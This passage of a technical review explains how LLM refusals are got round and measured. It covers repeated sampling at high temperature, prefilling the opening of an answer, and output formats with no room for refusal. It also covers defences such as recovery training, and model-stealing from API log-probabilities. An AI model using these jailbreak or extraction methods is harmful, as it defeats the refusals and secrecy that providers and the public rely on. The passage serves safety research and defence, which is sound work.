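Real refusals also depend heavily on their opening words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals from Qwen 2.5 7B under greedy decoding, on one set of harmful requests, began with exactly the same words. At a high temperature, 43% of the model's answers to requests it normally refused departed from the usual opening within four tokens. About half of those answers no longer matched any known refusal, and the rest still refused but with different wording.

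### Eleven models and 49 settings

In the best-known demonstration, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested open-weight models under many sampling settings. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), changing only these settings raised the rate of harmful answers across 11 models from 0% to more than 95%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain how the 2023 study counted successes. The study drew eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful and a classifier judged it, so one bad answer in 392 was enough for a request to count as a success. On Llama 2 13B, the method succeeded on 89% of requests, compared with 31% for GCG, an attack that adds a specially chosen string to the request.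 But GCG got only one answer per request, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests, drawing 49 answers to each request at every setting. A single answer's average chance of success stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. When they counted a request as a success if any of its 49 answers succeeded, the success rate rose as the settings became more random. They concluded that the large increase came from combining random settings with many attempts, and that the settings alone explained little of it.

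### More attempts at the same setting

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. The result also depends on how the risk is spread across requests, even when the average stays the same:

| How the risk is spread | Average success per attempt | Requests with a success in 100 attempts |
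|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half have none | 1% | 43% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

A sampling setting can leave the average success rate unchanged and still help an attacker who retries. Suppose a model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80. An attacker succeeds on 20% of the requests however often they try. If another setting gives every request a 20% chance per attempt, a single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, but 49 attempts at each request will succeed at least once on practically all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. At higher temperatures, the success rate fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above it.

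Newer models show the same pattern. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), temperature had little effect on whether a single attempt succeeded, and greedy decoding was if anything slightly less safe. But with 1,000 attempts, the higher of two temperatures raised the success rate from 61% to 71% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 51% on Gemma 3 1B.

An attacker may not need unusual settings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 7B for 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, using the serving software's default temperature and the original wording. The model had refused all 50 when asked for one answer each. With 100 answers each, the share of requests counted as successes was 100% by a keyword check, 80% by the classifier from the 2023 study, 50% by a stricter judge, and about 42% by an informal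 reading by hand.

The keyword check only looks for common refusal phrases, so it also counts incoherent answers as successes. Repeated sampling makes such errors much more likely to affect the result for a request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, sampling 100 answers per request will make 63% of requests look successful even when the model never gives a harmful answer. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be far too unreliable for picking out the worst of 100.

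### Results on newer models

In the largest recent test, Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on 2,650 harmful and harmless requests. For each request that a model refused under greedy decoding, they sampled ten answers at each of three temperatures. At the highest temperature, an average of 91.9% of the answers were still coherent refusals. The table shows the percentage of these requests that received at least one coherent non-refusal among the ten answers.

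| Model | Lowest temperature tested | Highest temperature tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 15.6 |

Both columns use the same number of attempts, so the increase comes from the changed distribution. But even at the lowest temperature, ten attempts produced answers to up to a sixth of the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding. The gap that the 2023 study reported therefore remains, though it is much smaller in this test, which used far fewer attempts and counted only coherent answers.

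Newer models weren't consistently better. Qwen3.8 27B did worse than the smaller and older Qwen3.5 9B at every temperature, and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, had the lowest rate at the lowest temperature. Llama isn't fully comparable, because Howard and colleagues gave it a different rule for discarding unlikely tokens. With Llama's usual rule, nearly all its output at the highest temperature was incoherent. Some of the refused requests were harmless, so answering them may be an improvement.

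Temperature affects the safety of some models more than others. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a higher temperature always increased harmfulness in models based on Llama but had no discernible effect in those based on Mistral. In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), attacks on most models succeeded more often at higher temperatures, but Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model from Nvidia, was similarly vulnerable at any temperature, with the attack success rate moving only from 53.3% to 53.9%.

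There is less evidence on models that reason before answering, and Howard and colleagues switched reasoning off in their tests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested two reasoning models trained with its method to decide whether a request was safe before they began to reason. Attacks still succeeded more often as sampling became more random, and temperature had a larger effect than top-p or top-k. So deciding early whether to refuse doesn't remove the problem, but two models are too few to show how large it is for reasoning models in general. These tests also leave out the strongest hosted models, some of which no longer let users change the settings.

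A higher temperature can make a model less predictable without making it more compliant. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled each answer a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% of requests changed label between seeds, but full compliance was at its lowest, 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some answers had become too incoherent to be useful.

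Labels also changed for 5% to 12% of requests under greedy decoding, which should give the same answer every time. Small differences in the arithmetic on graphics processors can change a greedy answer, and the judge sometimes labeled the same kind of answer differently. Much of the instability in Llama 3.1 8B came from requests for copyrighted text. Of these, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. Developers disagree less about whether a model should refuse requests about self-harm, and training probably gives clearer guidance on them. Larsen proposes penalizing inconsistent refusals during safety training, which might help most with borderline requests such as those for copyrighted text.

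### What a reported rate should include

Larsen recommends one answer per request for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and ten when a test combines several temperatures. That is enough to find a model's usual response but far too few answers to find rare failures. If a model complies with a harmful request 1% of the time, ten answers have less than a 10% chance of including a failure.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting a success rate together with the settings, the number of attempts, the rule for stopping, the judge, and whether the rate counts answers or requests. They also recommend showing how the rate grows with the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (2026) supports this last recommendation. It found that attacks differ in how quickly their success grows and where it levels off, which a single final figure can hide.

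Researchers who propose a new attack should also try the original request as many times as they try the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature and succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the small gap between 83% and 88% may not mean anything. Many of the requests were also harmless, such as those asking for advice about dating apps or how subscription websites work, and answering them shouldn't count as a safety failure.

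A developer who tests several settings might publish the worst result from any one of them, but different settings can fail on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this with variations of two jailbreak methods, where the most successful variation failed on some requests where others succeeded. The developer should also report how many requests the model failed on under at least one setting, along with the total number of attempts. Without that total, a model tested under more settings could look less safe only because it had more chances to fail.

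Many current tests cover fewer sampling settings than this. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested each open-weight model only at its recommended settings. That is reasonable for measuring ordinary use, but anyone who runs the weights can choose other settings. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* used greedy decoding throughout and acknowledges that its results may overstate how often a model refuses when it samples.

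### Estimating failures that are too rare to see

If each request has a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful answer, a service that receives a million requests a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average. An ordinary test has almost no chance of finding such a rare failure. Even if the risk were one in 10,000, a test of 500 answers would find a failure only about 5% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured the problem by brute force, drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak and the same settings for every draw. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 draws, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.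 Some of these increases may come from errors by the judge, since one false alarm per 10,000 answers would be enough to affect most requests.

Their alternative is importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. It draws answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then corrects for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the altered copy does, and h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers drawn from the copy, the estimate is

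risk ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

Suppose the copy gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. In 500 draws, about 50 answers are harmful. Each counts as 0.001, so they add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives a risk of 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues found that this method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights and a reliable judge. The altered copy must also be able to produce every answer the original could, because a harmful answer that the copy never gives would be missing from the estimate. They tested it only with single questions, on models without reasoning.

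The estimate also applies only to one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request and found that the risk could change by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700, so even a precise estimate for the original wording would have made the model look much safer than it was.

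In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the highest risk of failure among many requests. Let Q(n) be the probability of failure that only one request in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. It fits this curve to the ten riskiest requests in a test and extends it to larger n.

In an invented example, one request in 100 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests has a forecast risk of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 has a forecast risk of about one in 60. A test of 1,000 requests can therefore be used to predict a failure that is likely only in much wider use.

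Jones and colleagues used tests of 900 requests to forecast misuse across 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer might release a model based on them. The method assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker can easily send ones that don't. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, because that takes fewer resources than sampling and judging whole answers.

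A third method forecasts how many requests will fail as an attacker makes more attempts. The simplest approach would be to record how often each request succeeds in 100 attempts and apply the formula for repeated attempts. This treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as having no risk at all, so the forecast tends to be too low. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the risks of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If A(n) is the share of requests that succeed within n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

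A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) · (n/N)^α,

where the method estimates α from the spread of successes across requests. With α at 0.4 and 60% success after 100 attempts, it would predict 84% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the new method with three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. When it used 100 attempts to forecast the results of 1,000, its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the simple approach predicted 77%, the new method predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%. They also found that an attack weaker on the first attempt could overtake a stronger one within 15 attempts.

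This forecast assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal. It also approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, because a Beta distribution gives almost every request some risk. If half the requests had no risk, as in the earlier example, the real figure could never exceed 50%. Forecasts far beyond the tested range therefore depend more on the assumed distribution than on the data.

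### Keeping refusals at high temperatures

Some users have good reasons to choose a high temperature, such as wanting more varied stories. Howard and colleagues propose a way to allow this while keeping the refusals that greedy decoding would give. The server begins a greedy answer and compares its opening with a list of known refusals. If the opening matches one, the server finishes the greedy answer and returns it. As soon as the text no longer matches any of them, the server discards it and samples an answer at the user's chosen temperature.

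At the highest temperature tested, this increased the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused requests that got a coherent answer within ten attempts fell from 14.5–38.2%, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9%. Repeated attempts achieve less because the server returns the same greedy refusal each time. When the model didn't refuse, the method added only 2–4% to the typical response time, and at least 98% of these requests still got an ordinary sampled answer.

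Using a safety filter to decide which requests get greedy decoding preserved about as many refusals, but it took away variety in the model's responses to many requests it was willing to answer. The new method's remaining failures mostly began with refusals or evasions that weren't on its list.

The method can't improve on the model's greedy behavior, so it keeps mistaken refusals of harmless requests and gives no protection when the greedy answer is harmful. It also has to run on a server that the attacker doesn't control.

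## Why does choosing the first words of an answer weaken refusal?

Changing the sampling settings makes an unlikely opening somewhat more likely. With prefill, the attacker writes the opening instead of leaving it to sampling, and the model continues from words it would almost never have produced. In most open-weight models, this is enough to make a refusal unlikely.

### An opening the model did not choose

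In the earlier example with invented token numbers, a 3 opened the assistant's turn. With prefill, someone other than the model chooses the first tokens after the 3, and nothing in the sequence shows who chose them.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define this formally. Let x be the request and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the answer. Normally the software draws each token from P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the model's probabilities given the request and the answer so far. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first k tokens as ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, and the first token drawn from the model is

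yₖ₊₁ ~ P( · | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ).

The weights and the request stay the same. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defense, uses nearly the same definition and notes that a prefill can be a short phrase or several sentences.

The effect is easiest to see if we split a harmful answer h into its first k tokens and the rest:

P(h | x) = P(first k tokens | x) · P(rest | x, first k tokens).

Suppose safety training has reduced the first factor, the probability of the opening, to 0.001 but left the second, the probability of the rest given that opening, at 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009 and will almost never appear in an ordinary test. An attacker who only repeats the request has to wait for the unlikely opening to occur by chance. Prefill replaces the first factor with 1, which raises the probability to 0.9.

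Anyone who runs a model's weights can choose the first words of its answer. On a hosted model, the provider decides whether to allow this. Anthropic used to offer it to developers as a feature called prefill, but has since withdrawn it.

### Safety training a few tokens deep

The example assumed that safety training leaves the second factor high. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is roughly right, because training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

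The first piece of evidence is that refusals nearly always begin the same way. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began with one of two phrases 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 1.1 7B began with a single phrase 96.7% of the time.

They then took the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, and started their answers with a short refusal. Depending on the phrase used, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A base model can evidently finish a refusal it didn't start, so safety training could make a model look safe by changing little more than the first words of its answers.

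To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D = Σᵥ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) is the chat model's probability for token v and q(v) the base model's. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. If the chat model gives them 0.98 and 0.02 at the first position and the base model gives them 0.10 and 0.90, D is about 2.16. If the chat model gives 0.12 and 0.88 at a later position and the base model still gives 0.10 and 0.90, D is only about 0.002. In both real model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterward.

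Prefilling the start of the model's answer tests the same idea directly. Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful answer to 42.1% of the requests when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and to 57.0% when the first 40 were.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that refusal depends more on the first few tokens than on the rest of the answer. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most, and the attack success rate reached 88.9%. When they tightly limited how far training could change its predictions for the first five tokens, and only loosely limited changes to the rest, the rate was 4.6%.

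These models are old, and "shallow" describes their behavior better than their ability to detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that a model's internal state still contains a signal of harmful content deep into an answer, but the model doesn't reliably act on it once it has started answering.

### Why the training signal gathers at the start

Part of the explanation is that models get little training in refusing after they have begun to comply. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers have no reason to begin complying and then refuse. Training that scores the model's own answers has a similar gap, because once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening and so gets hardly any practice at recovering from one.

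*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. When a model trains on an example, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05, the gradient is 0.95. If the earlier words make the fifteenth almost certain, with a probability of 0.99, its gradient is only 0.01, so nearly all the learning happens at the start of the refusal.

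They prove a version of this for models that are almost certain of every later token, but real models are less certain. In their measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5, where the push is weaker but far from zero. They accept that the measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, so this is probably one cause among several. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) suggests another cause. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they also receive training signals from the rest of the answer.

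### Fifty models, with and without prefill

The largest test so far shows that newer models have the same weakness. Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 clearly harmful requests, many of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they wrote five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill, for a total of 115 attempts.

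Two other models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. One rated, from 0 to 5, how much an answer would help someone cause harm, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. An attempt counted as a success only if the rating was at least 4 and the second judge's verdict was yes.

For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without any prefill. They divided these answers into 23 groups of five and picked the most successful group, just as they picked the most successful kind of prefill. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one success.

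| Model | 5 attempts, no prefill | 5 attempts, best kind of prefill | 115 attempts, no prefill | 115 attempts, all kinds of prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 91.6 | 8.9 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without reasoning | 14.5 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 87.2 | 7.3 | 97.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 16.2 | 96.1 |
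| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 |

The matched baseline of 115 attempts without prefill shows that repeated attempts alone explain most of the success on Llama 3.1 8B but little of it on Kimi-K2-Thinking. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, 115 attempts succeeded on 8.9% of requests without prefill and on all of them with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, they already succeeded on 93.3% without prefill. A study that reported only the results with prefill would have made the two models look equally affected.

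The baseline can't show how much of the increase came from prefilling and how much came from trying many variations. The plain attempts repeated one wording, while the prefilled ones used 115 different openings, and other research has found that ordinary paraphrases can change a model's risk greatly. A second baseline with 115 rewordings of each request would help separate the two effects. This problem matters less for the best single kind of prefill, where five attempts were enough for most of the increase.

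An attacker also wouldn't know in advance which kind works best on a given model. The most reliable kind averaged 73.7% across the six large recent models (all in the table except Llama).

Larger models were generally no safer. With all 115 prefills, the attack's success rate was 96.6% on the smallest Llama 3 chat model (1 billion weights) and 97.2% on the largest (405 billion). In one family of Qwen reasoning models, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion weights to 84.4% at 235 billion.

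### Reasoning models and the judges

Qwen3-Next Thinking held up best in the table, but its score depends heavily on the rule that both judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Under that rule, attacks succeeded on 32.4% of requests. With the most effective kind of prefill for each judge, one judge alone would have counted successes on 87.7% of requests and the other on 97.2%. A prefill written specifically for this model raised the joint figure to 54.8%. Prefill clearly weakened the model by all of these measures, but it is harder to tell how much better it did than the others.

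For most of the reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. Successful attacks typically produced harmful content in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers counted these as successes, which makes sense for open-weight models because whoever runs one can read everything it generates. The same output might do no harm on a service that hides the reasoning.

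gpt-oss-120b behaved differently. It rejected most requests when the prefill was in its reasoning, and all the attempts together succeeded on only 25.1%. When it went straight to the final answer without reasoning, they succeeded on every request. Reasoning seems to give this model a chance to recover, so its protection depends on software outside the weights letting it reason.

Automatic judges make mistakes, and 115 attempts per request give them more chances to do so, as in the tests of repeated sampling. In the baseline, they recorded a success on only 0.6% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, so they rarely counted a plain refusal as a success. But prefilled answers are harder to judge than refusals because they can sound cooperative while containing little of use. The researchers read some answers and found a few errors in both directions, which didn't appear to change the overall trends.

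The judges also couldn't establish whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues didn't check, because doing so would take expertise in sensitive subjects. They expect most answers to be largely right, given the models' accuracy on harmless questions.

### How useful the answers were

An attack that gets past a refusal but damages the answer is less dangerous. Struppek and colleagues compared successful prefilled answers with those of "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered to remove refusals. They used GPT-5.2 to select the clearer, more complete and more detailed answer in each pair. It selected the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for gpt-oss-120b, but the altered model's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

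The results were different on harmless mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96.2% of them, but when it skipped its reasoning, its accuracy fell by between 10 and 54 percentage points with almost every kind of prefill. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy with most kinds. Skipping the reasoning probably caused most of gpt-oss-120b's loss. It may have hurt answers to the harmful requests less because those mainly called for factual knowledge. This may not hold for technically demanding requests, which the study didn't include.

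### Required output formats

Many services also let developers require a fixed format for the answer, such as a form with named fields or a choice from a list. In one common method, the serving software works out which tokens the format allows at each step and removes the others before sampling. Prefill is the extreme case, allowing only one token at each of the first k steps.

If the output format has no room for a refusal, the model can't give one, however high a refusal would score. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) identifies such safety failures when models have to answer in multiple-choice form, even though the request is undisguised. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar problem when the output has to follow a formal grammar.

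One way for a service to keep output formats useful without preventing refusals is to always allow a refusal in place of the required output. Developers would then have to write programs that can handle refusals.

### Training a model to recover

If models can't recover from a bad start because they never practiced it, the obvious repair is to let them practice. Qi and colleagues built training examples from a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. Training then minimizes

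−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ),

which makes the refusal more likely even after the harmful opening. In half the examples k was zero, so the model also kept practicing ordinary refusals. In the rest, k varied between 1 and 100. They used 256 harmful requests and mixed in harmless ones with the model's original answers.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate of attacks that prefilled five tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of attacks that prefilled 40 fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of attacks through the sampling settings also fell, from 54.9% to 11.3% on the same set of requests. In a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

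Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with a control. They trained one copy of the model further on ordinary refusals and gave another copy recovery training with 50-token openings. Prefills of 25 tokens succeeded on 75.3% of requests against the first copy and 3.8% against the second. With 100 tokens, the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%. More ordinary refusal examples don't solve the problem. Recovery training works much better, but its protection weakens as the prefill gets longer, and it carried over poorly to harmful text placed later in an answer.

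Another approach trains the model to respond as though the prefill weren't there. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, recorded a model's next-token probabilities after a plain harmful request, then trained it to give the same probabilities at each position of the prefill. They measured the extra compliance that prefill caused:

P(comply | request and prefill) − P(comply | request).

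This score fell from 52% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 36% to 0% on Gemma 3 27B. A score of zero means only that prefill no longer increased compliance; the model could still comply equally often with and without it. The test used only 50 pairs of requests and prefills, too few to rule out a failure rate of several percent. Gautam and colleagues trained only small add-on sets of weights, and training the whole model might give different results.

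Three related methods failed because they trained the model to match its internal states over the request with and without the prefill. These models process text from left to right, so a prefill can't affect the state at any earlier token. The states therefore already matched, and the training had nothing to correct.

### Recovering from bad reasoning

Reasoning models also need to recover in the middle of their reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed how strongly a model depends on its starting point by giving it the first 200 words of another model's reasoning and measuring the share of safe final answers. The safest of their DeepSeek-based models dropped from 72.2% to 35.1% safe answers when it continued the least safe model's reasoning. The least safe model rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued the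 safest one's.

The RECAP method adds flawed openings to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training rewards the good ones. The model's responses to harmful requests start with unsafe reasoning, and its responses to some harmless requests start with overcautious reasoning, so it earns a reward only by abandoning that reasoning. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, RECAP raised the share of safe answers after a flawed opening from 79.2% to 98.7% on an 8-billion-weight model and from 80.5% to 98.1% on a 14-billion-weight one. When an attacker restarted the smaller model's reasoning from the same flawed opening, for three rounds in all, 97.4% of its answers were still safe. The smaller model also refused fewer harmless requests.

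The model was less safe when every harmful request in training began with flawed reasoning than when a moderate share did, because it didn't learn to start safely by itself. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that adding bad starts to its own training method made two models safer under prefill but lowered their safety scores on ordinary requests. Peng and colleagues saw improvements in both situations, so this trade-off may depend on the rest of the training.

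The RECAP scores are also not comparable with those of Struppek and colleagues, because the RECAP scores cover only the final answer. A model that wrote out harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused would count as safe under RECAP but as a successful attack in Struppek and colleagues' study. For an open-weight model, the relevant count is the stricter one, which includes the reasoning.

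Some methods deepen safety training without relying mainly on bad starts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages. This raised its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe tokens, averaged over positions 20 to 100, from 3.3 to 9.0, and also improved resistance to prefill. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found a large and lasting difference in probabilities from the base model on harmful requests, though that alone doesn't prove resistance to attack. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defense designed for other jailbreaks and found that it cut the average success rate of prefill across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate was 5.5% or below on three of the models, but the paper concludes that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefill.

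None of these defenses stops someone who is willing to retrain an open-weight model. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained Llama 2 remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although the attack often worked less well than it had without recovery training. Recovery training is more useful on a hosted service that offers prefill, where a developer can choose the opening of an answer but can't change the weights.

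## What do output probabilities reveal about a hidden model?

Many providers of hosted models keep their models' weights, size and design secret. In 2024, two research teams showed that the log-probabilities some services return can reveal part of this design, and one recovered a whole layer from each of two commercial models. Outsiders can also use log-probabilities to check whether a provider has changed a model without saying so, which is a reason to keep offering them.

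### Why the scores give away the model's width

By its last layer, a language model has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The length of this list, d, is the model's width. The last layer is a matrix, W, that turns the d numbers into one logit for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

ℓ = W h.

W has v rows and d columns, and v is usually much larger than d. The 7-billion-weight version of the original LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it calculates each list of 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

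In a made-up example, a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each of the two hidden numbers by the matching weight in that token's row of W and adds the results.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A: h = (1, 2) | Prompt B: h = (3, 1) | Prompt C: h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| "The" | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
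| "Sydney" | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| "It" | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| "Perth" | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

Every logit for prompt C is twice the logit for A minus the logit for B. Someone could notice this from the three lists of logits without knowing W or h. The logits for any other prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, because two numbers determine all five logits. Every output therefore lies on one plane in a five-dimensional space. However many outputs an observer collects, only two are linearly independent, which shows that the model's width is two.

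The same holds for a full-size model. If Q is a matrix whose columns are the logits for n prompts, and H is a matrix of the matching hidden vectors, then Q = W H. The rank of Q, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, can't exceed d, and it reaches d with enough varied prompts.

Services return log-probabilities rather than logits, but this doesn't hide the pattern. Softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit in a list, so the differences between tokens stay the same. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, remove the unknown amount by subtracting the list's average from each entry:

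cᵢ = log pᵢ − (1/v) Σⱼ log pⱼ.

They prove that the results also lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions.

Computers round their numbers, so real outputs are never exact combinations of one another. Researchers instead calculate singular values, which measure how far the collected outputs extend in each independent direction. In the invented model, two singular values would be large and the rest close to zero. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) looked for this drop in six open models of known width. In five of them, the position of the drop gave the right width to within one. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

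### One layer of two OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and three universities then tried the method on five hosted models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
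| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, which were already old, and deleted the data afterward. For the other three models, they estimated the cost of recovering the layer but didn't do it, to protect the weights. OpenAI also asked them not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models.

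Even for ada and babbage, the recovered matrix wasn't exactly W. If someone doubled every number in W and halved every number in h, the logits would stay the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix G with d rows and columns,

(W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h,

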